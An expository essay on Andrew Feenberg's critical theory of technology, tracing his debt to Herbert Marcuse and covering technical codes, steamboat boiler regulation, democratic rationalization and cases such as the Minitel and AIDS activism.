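# Andrew Feenberg's critical theory of technology and its debt to Herbert Marcuse

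## What Marcuse argued and the problem he left to Feenberg

Andrew Feenberg (born 1943) is an American philosopher of technology and professor emeritus at Simon Fraser University in Vancouver. He argues that the design of machines and technical systems reflects social choices, and that the people who work and live with them should have a say in those choices. He took much of this, with large changes, from his teacher Herbert Marcuse (1898–1979), a German-American philosopher whom the student left of the 1960s read with enthusiasm. Marcuse had argued that modern technology serves domination because of how it is built, and that a free society would need a different technology. He never worked out in detail what that technology would be like, and Feenberg's theory starts from this unanswered question.

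Feenberg arrived at the University of California, San Diego, in 1965. In *Marcuse and the Rise of the New Left* (2021), an interview for the podcast Below the Radar, he recalled that he had already studied Martin Heidegger and the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács in Paris, and that he and Marcuse met every week for a term to argue about Heidegger's *Being and Time*. San Diego then had perhaps 25 students who considered themselves leftists. Feenberg and some of the others founded a magazine, *Alternatives*, mainly to write about the Vietnam War, and Marcuse gave them an article. In May 1968 Feenberg was back in Paris, attending Jacques Derrida's lectures, when the government closed the university and the students took to the streets. He completed his doctorate in 1972 and was, by his own account, one of the last two students to finish under Marcuse.

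Feenberg's theory kept the politics of the 1960s New Left, which wanted participatory democracy and had little interest in Soviet communism. In *Transforming Technology*, the revised edition of his 1991 book, Feenberg (2002) writes that the 1960s remade socialism as a radical democratic idea, opposed to rule by experts in the West and by party officials in the East, and this is the socialism he defends.

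### Reason and domination

Marcuse belonged to the Frankfurt School, a group of German Marxist philosophers and social scientists based around the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt between the wars. Most of them went into exile under Hitler. The other leading members were Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno. The Frankfurt School saw technical progress and domination advancing together in the twentieth century, whereas Enlightenment thinkers had expected domination to recede as reason advanced. Feenberg (2013), in *The Mediation is the Message*, calls this the paradox of rationality.

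Romantic writers had long ago responded to this disappointment by rejecting reason itself, favoring passion over calculation and life over mechanism. The Frankfurt School wanted to criticize reason while remaining rational, which is harder. To do this, a critic has to show that the dominant kind of reason is one of several, and that this kind, rather than reason in general, causes the damage.

Marcuse also had a Marxist reason for turning to technology. Marx believed that capitalism held production back, so his followers could demand a society that was both more humane and more productive. But postwar capitalism, in Marcuse's phrase, delivered the goods, so technical success began to justify the system instead of counting against it. Critics who still objected had to say what was wrong with the technology itself.

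### The quarrel with Weber

Marcuse's argument is easiest to follow as a reply to Max Weber (1864–1920), the German sociologist who made rationalization central to his account of modern history. For Weber, an arrangement is substantively rational when it realizes a particular value, such as feeding a population or preserving a social hierarchy. It is formally rational when it makes calculation and control as exact as possible, whatever the purpose. Rationalization is the spread of calculation and control at the expense of older, value-laden ways of acting. Weber knew that capitalists and bureaucrats rise to the top wherever this happens, yet he held that formal rationality is free of values. Feenberg finds it puzzling that a neutral method should keep putting the same people on top.

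Marcuse took up the puzzle in his essay "Industrialization and Capitalism in the Work of Max Weber". Feenberg (1996) reconstructs his answer in *Marcuse or Habermas*, using efficiency as an example. Defined as a ratio between inputs and outputs, efficiency applies equally to a capitalist firm, a communist economy and an Amazonian tribe. But before anyone can use the ratio, someone has to decide what counts as an input and an output, who may offer and acquire them and on what terms, and what counts as waste or as a hazard. Societies decide these matters differently, so no actual measurement of efficiency is neutral, even though the ratio itself may be.

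Marcuse's test case is Weber's claim that a rationally run enterprise needs bureaucratic control from above. Marcuse replied that this holds only where the workers own neither the tools nor a share in the results. Such workers have little reason to care whether the firm succeeds, so managers must make them do what keeps it going. Marcuse argued that Weber had built this historical condition into the definition of economic rationality, which made the "separation of the workers from the means of production" look like a technical necessity.

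Feenberg strengthens the argument by adding that managers who assume workers will resist work are often right, because the structure of ownership gives workers no interest in the firm. An engineer who picks the machine that depends least on its operators' goodwill may therefore be calculating correctly, while also building the existing relation between owners and workers into the equipment. The same device is then used to control both nature and people. Marcuse called this way of reasoning and designing "technological rationality". It passes for neutral efficiency but embodies the aims of those who control production.

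The argument can hold even if everyone acted in good faith and the engineering was sound. But it requires that other workable designs exist, and Marcuse said little to show that they do. He mentioned the assembly line, but his target was the thinking of a whole epoch, and he did not examine particular machines.

In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Marcuse extended his criticism from the factory to the culture. He argued that public questions were turning into technical problems and that people were losing the means to ask whether things ought to be different. Such a society is one-dimensional because it recognizes the facts but has no place for the possibilities they contain. Marcuse traced the problem to pure science itself, before anyone applies it. Scientific abstraction separates a thing's measurable properties from its history and surroundings and sets aside what the thing might become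 by its own development, leaving only material for anyone to use.

Feenberg himself raises an obvious objection by comparing formal systems to rocks. Someone can throw a rock at a passer-by, and nobody concludes that rocks are biased toward violence. He thinks Marcuse's question still stands to some extent, since formal systems, unlike rocks, were invented for a purpose in a particular society. This is a reason to consider Marcuse's question but little more, because the purpose a method was invented for may not govern every later use of it.

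Feenberg kept the argument against Weber but dropped most of the argument about science. In the Below the Radar interview he described Marcuse's hope for a transformed science as speculation that is hard to believe. He also thinks this hope is dangerous. The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko won state backing for a politically approved genetics while his opponents lost their posts and in some cases their lives, and any proposal to bring politics into research still raises fears of a repetition. Feenberg sees technology as different because ordinary people take part in technical systems every day, as workers and users, and can press for changes from inside, while few of them have direct contact with natural science.

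### The mistaken picture of a technophobe

In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse wrote that liberation depends on keeping the existing technical base, since that base made it possible to satisfy needs and reduce toil. But people have to build it differently, so that new ends operate "in the construction of the machinery, and not only in its utilization". Readers have often thought he wanted to get rid of modern technology, a misreading that Feenberg corrected in 1996 and Domínguez Sánchez-Pinilla was still correcting at the end of 2025, in *La teoría crítica de la tecnología y la emancipación posible*. In *Hope for Our Technological Inheritance?*, Vieta takes the promise that technology can be rebuilt to be what sets Marcuse apart from Heidegger, Adorno and Horkheimer, who deplored the same consequences of technology. Feenberg, in the paper *Heidegger and Marcuse*, contrasts Marcuse only with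 Heidegger, saying that Heidegger sees technology as a fixed destiny while Marcuse sees it as still evolving.

Marcuse is partly to blame for the misreading. He called science political and technology ideological. Marxists had traditionally said such things of law or art, so a reader could fairly infer that a revolution should discard capitalist technology along with capitalist law. Elsewhere in the same book, he expected technological rationality to go on serving basic needs under socialism, as if it were neutral. Feenberg concludes that his teacher wanted the strongest possible critique of technology without rejecting technology as the Luddites did.

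His politics wavered in a similar way. Much of *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) describes a closed society that can absorb almost any opposition. It has won over the working class with consumer goods, and Marcuse looked for resistance among marginal groups whose weakness he admitted. He calls technology "the great vehicle of reification", where reification is the process by which human relations take on the character of things. Five years later, in *An Essay on Liberation* (1969), he calls science and technology "the great vehicles of liberation" and argues for a new technical base that would incorporate the sensibility of art. The later book puts more emphasis on an open future, but Marcuse had already called for reconstructing the machinery in 1964. Feenberg treats the two formulas as parts of a single theory that Marcuse lacked the concepts to state.

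### The Marcusian enigma

In *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), Feenberg complains that the Frankfurt School called for a radical reconstruction of technology without explaining the new relation to nature that this implied. He exempts Marcuse by name from this criticism, but adds that none of these critics, Marcuse included, came close to a concrete conception of the new technology. More than twenty years later, Feenberg still thought it unclear what Marcuse's reform would have entailed.

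Some of the obscurity comes from a real difficulty, which Feenberg called the "Marcusian enigma" in *Heidegger and Marcuse* (2005). According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the transformation cannot rest on completely new technical principles, but it cannot be a mere change of goals either. Levers and electric circuits will work the same way after any revolution, and Marcuse himself wanted to keep the inherited base. But if a free society could take over the existing machines and use them for better ends, then the machines were neutral all along and Weber was right. Marcuse needs something between the laws of nature and the wishes of the user that belongs to the technology but that people can change. Jürgen Habermas, the School's leading figure in the next generation, denied that any such thing exists.

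Feenberg's solution, which the reviewer calls deflationary but realistic, is to read Marcuse's term "technological rationality" more narrowly. He takes it to mean the particular pattern of aims that a society builds into its pursuit of efficiency and control, since every technology needs efficiency and control as such. He had already tried to define this pattern in the 1991 book with his concept of the technical code. Fischetti (2014), in *Filosofía de la tecnología y democracia por Andrew Feenberg*, replies that the term Feenberg finds obscure is dialectical: it describes a rationality that really exists and that people can also transform. This is a reasonable defence of Marcuse against the charge of muddle, but it gives a designer nothing to work with. Feenberg's reading at least lets a designer ask which features of a particular machine are required by physics and which reflect the owner's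 aims.

### Neither a neutral tool nor a destiny

Feenberg tries to occupy this middle ground in his 1991 book. In the opening chapter, he sorts the established views of technology into two families, a division he borrowed from the philosopher Albert Borgmann.

Instrumental theory, the ordinary view of governments and policy analysts, holds that technology is a neutral tool whose effects depend only on how people use it. On this view, a steam turbine will serve any purpose and any regime. It works everywhere because it rests on true statements about cause and effect, and it can be judged everywhere by the same standard, efficiency. Values can then only restrain technology from outside, and they always reduce efficiency when they do, as when a society protects its environment or renounces a reproductive technique because it holds life sacred.

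Substantive theory, which Feenberg ascribes to Heidegger and the French thinker Jacques Ellul, treats technology as an autonomous force that imposes its own way of life. Feenberg uses fast food as an illustration. An instrumentalist sees it as a nourishing meal with less fuss, but this judgment assumes that eating is a matter of taking in calories and ignores the family dinner, which reaffirmed the household every evening. Feenberg argues that people who choose a convenience often unintentionally choose a way of living along with it, though he does not claim that fast food caused the decline of the traditional family.

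Feenberg argues that both theories, though they seem opposed, leave people with a "take it or leave it" attitude. If technology is neutral, its design is not a political matter, and citizens can argue only about how widely to apply it. If technology is a culture of domination, they can only accept its advance, however bad the result, or retreat to a simpler life. They cannot change technology itself in either case. He thinks this is why so many critics try to keep technology out of areas such as childbirth, the family or religion. He doubts that such limits will hold, because people cannot agree where to set them and the only value modern societies still agree on is efficiency, which the limits are supposed to keep out.

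Feenberg's historical evidence comes from two countries that tried to use Western technology for their own ends. Japan before the Second World War imported it to preserve national independence and a distinct culture, and the Soviet Union imported it to build communism. Feenberg argues that both ended up resembling the civilization they had meant to surpass. A defender of instrumental theory can reply that ordinary people simply preferred prosperity to ideology. Feenberg answers that a truly neutral tool should have been able to serve many different ends, and in these cases it did not. Substantive theorists will say they predicted this outcome, but Feenberg explains it differently. He argues that only a strong state could shut out the world market, and that such a state could sustain itself only with the authoritarian methods of capitalist industry, which subverted its original ends. The two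 cases are evidence against the view that technology is a neutral tool, but they cannot decide between Feenberg's explanation and the substantive one. Neither country put workers in control or gave the public a part in technical decisions, so neither shows where a democratic path would have led.

Feenberg agrees with substantive theory that technology shapes a whole way of life, but like instrumental theory he rejects fatalism. He calls technology ambivalent, meaning that it can develop along different paths because social values enter its design as well as its use. Firms can organize production by assembly line or by work teams. Engineers can design computers to tighten control or to widen communication, and planners can build a city around cars or around public transport. People who consistently follow one of these paths become, over time, different kinds of people in a different kind of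 society. Feenberg likens the contest over which path to take to a "parliament of things".

Feenberg wrote the book as the communist regimes were breaking down, to revive a democratic socialism that they had never practised. He begins with Marx, admiring his critique of industry but rejecting his trust in the state as the agent of technical change. He then turns to what people can do within technical systems, with the computer as his main example. In the later chapters, he argues that redesign can reconcile goals such as participation and a clean environment with efficiency, against the belief that a society must become poorer by choosing them. He aims to show this using existing scientific and technical knowledge.

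Feenberg compares Marcuse with Michel Foucault, the French historian of prisons and hospitals, in the fourth chapter, "The Bias of Technology". The chapter grew out of a paper that Feenberg wrote with Andreas Huyssen for a conference in Urbino in 1980, and an essay of the same name appeared in a volume on Marcuse that Feenberg co-edited in the late 1980s. Foucault's studies of drill, inspection and record-keeping supply the detail that Marcuse's theory lacks, but Feenberg thinks that both men's theories have the same two problems. They describe people as so thoroughly formed by the system that it is hard to see who would resist it, and they tie knowledge so tightly to power that it is hard to see how their own criticism could be true. He thinks they blamed reason and technology as such for the effects of a particular social order. He therefore had to explain how that order becomes built into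 technology and how people who live with the technology could remove its influence.

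## The technical code: how social values become technical standards

In Feenberg's theory, the technical code is the rule by which a society turns its values and interests into technical specifications, which it then takes for granted. Steam boiler codes are a clear example. They specify how thick the metal must be and which valves a boiler needs, and these requirements reflect a judgment about how much danger passengers should have to accept. An engineer can follow the code fifty years later without knowing that people once fought over it.

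A technical code differs from an ideology because it does not depend on belief. In the 1991 book, Feenberg places it where ideology and technique meet. The values are built into procedures and equipment, so a worker who thinks the assembly line is unjust must still keep up with it. A technical code also differs from a legal rule, though statutes may contain parts of it. *Transforming Technology* compares the traffic code, which anyone can look up, with the prestige ranking of cars, which no manual records although everybody knows that a Mercedes outranks a Volkswagen. Technical codes are partly written and partly unwritten. Engineering manuals contain standards of strength and reliability, but the rule that engineers should favor machines that leave decisions to management is unwritten. An observer has to infer it from the designs that firms keep choosing.

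In *Democratic Rationalization*, an essay first published in 1992, Feenberg says that the technical code expresses the standpoint of the dominant social groups but is not merely a psychological disposition. Engineers can apply it in good faith, without any hidden motive, because they learn it as what good work ordinarily means.

Feenberg uses the term "technical code" in a broad and a narrow sense and does not always distinguish them. In the broad sense, any technical object has a code. In the narrow sense, the term refers to the technical code of capitalism, the rule of choosing techniques that preserve "operational autonomy", or management's freedom to decide without regard to custom, workers' preferences or harm to outsiders. Steamboat boilers, his best-documented case, fit only the broad sense because the public forced a standard on the owners.

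### From several designs to one necessity

Feenberg argues that several designs can usually do a given job, so technical criteria alone do not determine which one is adopted. Social groups make the final choice. Their choice becomes a standard that later designs presuppose, and people who know only the standard mistake it for a technical necessity. The technical code thus supports what Feenberg calls hegemony, a domination so much a part of everyday life that the people under it take it for the natural order.

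Underdetermination is the idea that technical criteria leave the choice of design open. Feenberg took it from constructivist sociologists, who hold that successful and failed machines require the same kind of explanation, so one cannot explain a success by saying that the machine worked. Two of them, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, applied this method to the early bicycle in 1984.

Two different machines were then called bicycles. Sportsmen rode the high-wheeler, which had a huge front wheel. It was fast because the pedals turned that wheel directly, but it was easy to fall off. People who wanted transport preferred the safety bicycle, which had two equal wheels and was safer but less exciting. Both were in use for years, and neither was an early stage of the other. Which was better depended on whether the rider wanted to race or to get about, and no calculation could settle that. The safety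 bicycle won and received all the later improvements, so the high-wheeler now looks like its clumsy ancestor.

The bicycle is good evidence that the choice between designs was open at the start, but weaker evidence about the outcome. Once chain drive and air-filled tires had made the safety bicycle fast as well as safe, even racers had reason to switch, and a determinist can say that the better machine won. Feenberg thinks development might have followed the high-wheeler instead, but nobody can now find out how far that design could have been improved.

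If social choices shape technology this deeply, a different society might seem to need different technical principles. Feenberg called this difficulty the Marcusian enigma. *Transforming Technology* avoids it by separating technical elements from whole devices. Elements such as springs, levers and electric circuits are nearly neutral between rulers and ruled. They are like words, and a device is like a sentence. A sentence must be grammatical, but grammar does not explain why someone chose that sentence over another. Similarly, a machine must work, but other machines would have worked too. Technology is therefore ambivalent, because the same elements can be combined in rival ways, and an invention can threaten the people in power until they find a design that suits them.

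The assembly line is Feenberg's main link between technical codes and class. Its parts work on mechanical principles that have nothing to do with politics, but he argues that their arrangement rests on the assumption that workers do not care how the firm fares, an assumption Marcuse discussed in his dispute with Weber. The line breaks skilled work into simple motions and sets their pace, so the conveyor does much of what a foreman used to do. This increased control raises productivity. Feenberg draws here on Harry Braverman's and David Noble's Marxist studies of work, and he supports Marcuse's argument with the example of an actual machine, which it had lacked.

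In *Democratic Rationalization*, Feenberg writes that an economy of worker-owned cooperatives would not see the assembly line as an advance. In *Transforming Technology* he writes only that such an economy might not, and the evidence supports only this weaker claim. Cooperatives that sell in a market also need output, and their members might well vote for a conveyor and shorter hours. The Soviet record does not settle the matter, because when early experiments in workers' control reduced efficiency, the new rulers went back to one-man management without considering whether to adapt the equipment.

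### Formal bias

Feenberg accepts that the assembly line treats everyone alike, but he uses the concept of formal bias to explain why this does not justify it. Ordinary prejudice, which he calls substantive bias, means applying different standards to different people, as when an employer rejects applicants of one race. Formal bias means applying the same standard to everyone in circumstances where that standard favors some of them. His example is a school test that requires familiarity with the culture of one class or ethnic group. A computer can mark every paper by the same key, without error or malice, and still pass mainly the children who grew up in that culture. The neutral marking is part of how the bias works because it makes the result look fair.

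A critic exposes substantive bias by showing that a claim about a group's abilities is false. With formal bias, the facts may all be correct, so the critic has to examine the context. For a test, this includes who wrote it, who takes it and what the marks lead to. Feenberg adds that the critic must show that the unequal result is no accident and that it reproduces a relation of domination.

Feenberg needs this condition because almost every standard favors somebody. An eyesight test for pilots favors people with good eyes, and few would call that an injustice. But the condition also means that critics cannot identify injustice using the concept of formal bias alone. They must already know which relations count as domination, and designers who want to remove the bias need some idea of what a fair result would be, but Feenberg's account of formal bias doesn't provide either.

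### Exploding boilers

Feenberg uses American steamboat boilers as an example, drawing on a well-known article by the historian John G. Burke. In Feenberg's account, the city of Philadelphia consulted experts in 1816 after several terrible explosions. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, reported to Congress in 1837 on how to build safer boilers. Boilermakers and shipowners resisted, Congress hesitated to interfere with private property, and no effective law passed until 1852. By then, Feenberg says, accidents had killed 5,000 people. The law required thicker walls and safety valves, and the accident rate fell sharply. These features became part of the definition of a boiler, and it was now a crime to leave them out to save money.

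The dates need small corrections. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* puts the first deadly explosion in June 1816 and the Philadelphia inquiry in 1817. The Franklin Institute delivered its report on explosions in 1836 and a second, on boiler materials, in 1837. The death toll also looks too high, though Feenberg's argument does not depend on the exact number. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an economic study that tests Burke's history, cite an estimate of 3,270 deaths nationwide between 1816 and 1848. Their own data for the western rivers, where most of the explosions happened, imply about 770 more from 1849 to 1852, for a total of roughly 4,000. The total would be higher if seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the law, as the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* claims.

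Boilers had been getting safer all along, which is more awkward for him. Burke described an unregulated system that failed until federal law fixed it. Langlois and colleagues found that explosions on the western rivers fell from 0.080 per million person-miles in 1825, counting both passengers and crews, to 0.006 in 1851. They attributed the fall to better machinery and perhaps to more concentrated ownership. The first federal law, passed in 1838, had no measurable effect. It gave inspectors no criteria, and their only income was a five-dollar fee from the owner for each inspection. The 1852 law, which required a yearly water-pressure test at one and a half times the working pressure, did make a difference. In 1853 the rate was 0.002, when the earlier trend would have given almost 0.010.

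These figures support Feenberg's central point, that the market and the legislature could produce different levels of safety and therefore different boilers. But he makes too little of ignorance, since people cannot choose a safe design until they know what makes an unsafe one fail. Many steamboat men believed that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the gas then exploded. The Franklin Institute disproved this in experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry, but it printed only 500 copies of the report outside its own journal.

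However, some of the remedy did not depend on knowing why boilers burst. The Philadelphia panel of 1817 could not explain the explosions, but according to Invention & Technology it recommended two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering. The state legislature ignored the advice. Science had little to do with the 35-year delay before the law of 1852 required a locked valve.

Owners and reformers sometimes agreed. Western shipowners wanted the government to pay for inspections, and owners also pressed for the licensing of engineers. Official backing did not guarantee that a device was good. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats as a failure a patent safety guard that the Treasury introduced under the 1852 law. The standard also took a long time to establish. Feenberg ends the story with the uniform code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.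 Design World dates its first edition to 1914, nine years after a boiler explosion in a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people.

### The factory debate of 1844

Feenberg finds an earlier version of today's arguments about regulation in the British parliamentary debate of 1844 on factory labor. Lord Ashley argued for stricter limits on the work of women and children to protect the family. He said machinery was taking mothers from their homes, and he was outraged that women were forming clubs, drinking and smoking. Sir James Graham replied that shorter hours would disrupt the schedule for recovering the cost of machines, reduce wages, and send trade to foreign competitors. He and his allies called the reform a "false principle of humanity". Factory owners had installed machines suited to child workers and then cited those machines as a reason to keep employing children.

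The predicted ruin did not happen. Work became more intensive, and children went to school instead, later starting work with the skills and discipline that new machinery required. Feenberg concludes that a technical system can adapt to very different social demands.

Feenberg simplifies the history. He presents Graham as the factory owners' representative, but Graham was the Home Secretary and had introduced the bill himself. The Act of 1844 shortened children's hours but left them in the mills, and getting them out took decades, during which British industry grew much richer. The case shows that mechanized industry did not need child labor permanently, but not that ending it at once would have cost little.

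### What better standards cost

Feenberg uses both cases to argue that safety and clean air don't always come at the expense of prosperity. He thinks the belief that they do confuses exchange with design. In exchange, more of one thing means less of another, but a good design can improve several things at once because a single part can do several jobs. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon called this feature concretization. Also, once a standard has settled, people treat the thickness of a boiler wall as part of the boiler's ordinary cost rather than a separate expense for safety.

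The steamboats provide a better example of such a design than any Feenberg gives. Captains kept up steam at landings to save time, but the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water ran low, the exposed metal weakened, and most explosions happened at or near the dock. Langlois and colleagues report that shortly before 1852 boats widely adopted the "doctor" pump, which could feed the boiler while the boat stood still. Crews no longer had to choose between safety and a quick departure. This is evidence that good design can remove a conflict between two aims. But the pump spread before the effective law, so it is not evidence that political pressure is needed to produce such designs.

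An economist would reply that many standards have no solution of this kind. The 1852 law capped boiler pressure at 110 pounds per square inch, which limited the power an owner could get from a given engine. Thicker plates use more iron, and owners still pay for it even if nobody notices it or records it as a cost of safety.

Feenberg can answer part of this objection. Pollution also imposes costs on taxpayers and victims that ordinary accounts omit, so a cleaner process may prove more efficient once those costs are included. He also distrusts the figures in many cost-benefit studies, which depend on rough prices for things like an asthma attack or a day of trout fishing.

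Feenberg concedes that the demands of new groups have visible costs at first, and that clumsy responses reduce efficiency until engineers find better designs. He accepts that cost-benefit analysis has some use in these transitional periods. This is a larger concession than he makes it seem, because a transition can last for decades, and the people who bear its costs may not be those who benefit afterwards. Feenberg says that better designs can "usually" be found, but boilers and child labor are both cases in which the reformers won and the standard lasted. To judge how often redesign removes the cost, one would also have to look at standards that stayed expensive or that governments withdrew. His argument shows that a cost calculated for today's equipment is not permanent. It does not justify his further suggestion that one can often ignore current objections because they will soon disappear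 under a new standard.

### Habermas's objection

Jürgen Habermas had raised a more basic difficulty in his 1968 essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'". He argued that technology is a project of the human species as a whole, not of any class or period. People have always had to act on nature to live, and their tools have taken over the work of the limbs, then of the muscles, the senses and finally the brain. As long as humans live by labor, they will have an interest in controlling nature successfully under any regime. Marcuse had hoped for a technology that would treat nature as a partner instead of an object. Habermas answered that partnership belongs to communication between people and cannot replace technical control, so Marcuse's alternative had no content. He saw the political task as keeping technical thinking out of questions that citizens ought to settle by discussion.

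Feenberg replied in "Marcuse or Habermas" (1996) that Marcuse wanted people to recognize that natural things have potentialities of their own, which a designer can respect or ignore, not to converse with nature. Feenberg agrees that all technology involves control, but control in general is an abstraction. Actual machines control particular things on behalf of particular people, and a technical code is involved as soon as a designer has to choose those things and people. Habermas moved too quickly from what all technologies have in common to the conclusion that each one is neutral.

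Feenberg also uses Habermas's later theory to criticize him. In that theory, money and administrative power are media that coordinate people's actions without discussion, and they do harm when they spread into areas such as family life and schooling. Feenberg proposes counting technology as another such medium. He adds that critics must ask how these media are designed as well as how far they should reach.

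In other works Feenberg developed the reply into an analysis of two levels in all technical activity. Primary instrumentalization isolates the useful properties of a thing. A logger, for example, treats a tree as timber and ignores its place in the forest. Secondary instrumentalization fits these properties into a social and natural setting. The timber has to go with other materials, satisfy building rules and local taste, and suit the carpenter's skills and the habits of the people who will live in the house. The two levels are aspects of the same work rather than separate stages, since laws and markets already affect which trees the logger cuts. Habermas described the primary level and took it for the whole. Feenberg holds that capitalism keeps the secondary level unusually limited because the modern firm, as he argues in *Democratic Rationalization*, has shed most of the responsibilities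 for people and places that once went with technical power.

This answers the argument that machines must be neutral because everyone needs control over nature. It is a weaker answer to the charge that Marcuse's alternative is empty, since Feenberg fills it only with particular redesigns. In his 1991 book, Feenberg claims that such changes could add up to a different industrial civilization. The reforms to boilers and factory hours cannot support so large a claim, because both took place within capitalism and left the owners in charge.

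## Democratic rationalization: how users and citizens change technical systems

Feenberg thinks people who use a technology, work with it or suffer its effects can change it from inside by making it serve needs that its designers ignored. He calls this democratic rationalization. Legislatures can also change technology from outside, as Congress did with the boiler law and Parliament did when it shortened the factory day.

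### A contradiction in terms

The phrase "democratic rationalization" would have made no sense to Weber, for whom rationalization meant more calculation and control and ended in the "iron cage" of bureaucracy. In his view, people who resisted could appeal only to something irrational, such as passion or tradition. Feenberg uses the phrase to reject this choice between rational hierarchy and irrational protest. If hierarchy is only one way of organizing technology, people who oppose hierarchy can demand different technology rather than less of it. For example, residents who want a factory to stop polluting their river are demanding more calculation, because they are asking its engineers to account for a harm they had left out.

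Feenberg settled on the term "democratic rationalization" gradually. In his 1991 book, he called for "a profound democratic transformation of industrial civilization". A year later, in *Subversive Rationalization*, Feenberg (1992) named the process "subversive" because it requires technical advances that people can make only against the dominant hegemony. When he revised the essay, he replaced "subversive" with "democratic" but kept the same explanation, which fits the old word better. A change is subversive if it opposes the people in charge, but to be democratic it must also give more people a say, or at least serve more of them.

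*Transforming Technology* (2002) makes democratic rationalization one of two principles. The "principle of the conservation of hierarchy" is that people in charge can generally keep their position when they introduce new technology. The "principle of democratic rationalization" is that others can often use the same technology to undermine that position. Feenberg holds that the outcome depends on how much freedom subordinates have to act.

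### Acting from inside

Subordinates have some freedom to act because no plan covers everything. Feenberg draws on the French scholar Michel de Certeau, who distinguished the strategies of those who control an institution from the tactics of those who live within it. Managers design a system and assign the roles, but materials vary, machines break down and customers do unexpected things, so somebody on the spot has to improvise. A firm therefore depends on its workers and users having some freedom, even when its managers would prefer they had none. Feenberg calls this freedom their "margin of maneuver". Strong managers can cancel the effects of how people use it, but if managers have to keep compromising, small adjustments can add up and change the system.

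This is why Feenberg puts initiative before legal rights. He writes that legal forms "will remain hollow unless they emerge from the experience and needs" of people who resist. A right to be consulted about new machinery does little for workers who have never formed a view about machinery. But rules can matter more than this suggests. The steamboat law of 1852, for example, required a test that inspectors could carry out.

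Feenberg now calls his theory critical constructivism. It keeps the sociologists' finding that social groups shape designs, and adds a question from Marx and the Frankfurt School about why some groups have so little influence. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg answers that capitalist firms freed their managers from obligations to workers and neighbors, and that engineering developed in the service of those managers. Engineering's methods are rational, since they rest on evidence, but they reflect the priorities of the firms that first used them. The Soviet Union adopted those priorities when it imported Western factories.

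Feenberg also observes that the public usually intervenes after a technology is in use, and over one particular problem. The residents of Flint, Michigan, noticed that their tap water looked and smelled wrong, and a scientist who helped them found lead in it. Chemists know lead as an element with a certain atomic weight, but the residents saw it as a threat to their children's brains and a sign of racial discrimination. Feenberg argues that words like "health" and "security" let experts and the public understand each other, so that the experts can turn a complaint into a technical specification and design the remedy.

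### The Minitel

In the early 1980s, the French telephone company began giving its subscribers small terminals called Minitels. The government wanted to bring France into the information age by connecting households to databases. According to *Is Critical Constructivism Critical Enough?* (2022), a chapter by two of Feenberg's sympathetic critics, the company also hoped to get more use out of the country's 23 million phone lines and to spend less on printed directories and directory staff.

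The company feared that people would reject anything resembling office equipment, so it made the terminal look like an accessory to the telephone. Feenberg thinks this disguise unintentionally suggested to users that they should be able to talk to each other on the terminal, as they did on the telephone. Many were soon using it mainly for anonymous chat, in search of amusement, companionship and sex. He says they "hacked" the network by introducing conversation on a vast scale, where the planners had provided only for the central distribution of information.

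Users changed the network's purpose and the services it carried, but not who owned it. The 2022 chapter describes the case as absorption rather than hacking, because the telephone company adapted to the new habits and made a steady profit from the services other firms sold over the network. Advertisements for adult chat lines, known as *messageries roses*, covered the streets, embarrassing officials who preferred to talk about business users. On some of these lines, an operator played the part of a receptive woman.

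Both accounts can be true. The case is good evidence that engineers do not alone decide what a device is, but poor evidence of democracy, because any business that discovers an unexpected demand and sells to it has done much the same thing. Users got a service they wanted but no say in its prices, rules or future.

### AIDS patients and experimental treatment

Feenberg's second case is an organized movement with explicit demands. He argues that modern medicine has come to treat care as a side effect of technical treatment, and patients as objects who are more or less "compliant". This arrangement broke down in the 1980s, when doctors faced thousands of AIDS patients they could not cure.

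AIDS patients wanted access to experimental drugs, but doctors and officials had restricted entry to clinical trials, largely out of a paternalistic concern for patients' welfare. Feenberg sees a trial as one of the few ways a highly technical medical system can care for people it cannot yet cure, since it gives them attention and some hope. Many of the patients belonged to gay rights networks that had formed before the first diagnoses, so they could press their demand as a political group instead of as individuals in the consulting room.

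The patients succeeded in changing experimental procedure to open up access, and they gained a say in decisions about research. But drug companies still owned the drugs, and regulators still decided which ones to approve. Feenberg presents the struggle as only a partial recovery of medicine's caring function.

This is a much better example of democratic rationalization than the Minitel, because the patients knew what they were asking for and changed a rule that others had made for them. But the old restrictions, though paternalistic, also helped protect the trials. If patients can get a drug outside a trial, fewer of them will accept the risk of a placebo inside one, and it takes longer to learn whether the drug works. Future patients have an interest in that knowledge, but they cannot organize. Feenberg generally responds to such conflicts by looking for a design that serves both sides.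 For clinical trials, that means widening access without losing the comparison with a placebo, which may not always be possible.

### Computers for control or for communication

The fifth chapter of the 1991 book covers computers, automation and artificial intelligence. Feenberg updated it for the 2002 edition, where he argues that the computer is an especially clear example of an ambivalent technology. A program carries out orders that somebody wrote beforehand, so the machine resembles a hierarchy and suits people who want to run one. But computers also connect people, and a network that lets employees or citizens talk to each other can weaken a hierarchy that depends on keeping them uninformed.

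He finds the same choice in the history of automation. In 1952, the management writer John Diebold predicted that automation would free workers from machine-paced jobs and let them develop their abilities. About thirty years later, Harley Shaiken surveyed American industry and found computers making factories more authoritarian, because managers used them to extend their own power. Feenberg also draws on Larry Hirschhorn and Shoshana Zuboff, who thought in the 1980s that using computers this way was wasteful as well as unpleasant. Hirschhorn argued that automated systems always fail in ways their designers did not foresee, so they need workers who understand them. Zuboff distinguished automating a job, which replaces skill, from "informating" it, which uses data from the machine to teach the worker more about production. She thought managers resisted informating because their authority rested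 on knowing more than their subordinates.

Feenberg's example of a communication network comes from the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker with 125,000 employees. In 1986, its engineers built a conferencing system to help scattered project teams work together. It grew to 15,000 conferences. The company chose not to control the content, and employees set up sports clubs, a group for people with multiple sclerosis and a discussion of Heidegger. A leading design engineer started the Heidegger discussion with his coworkers because they had lost faith in their profession's picture of people as rational calculators.

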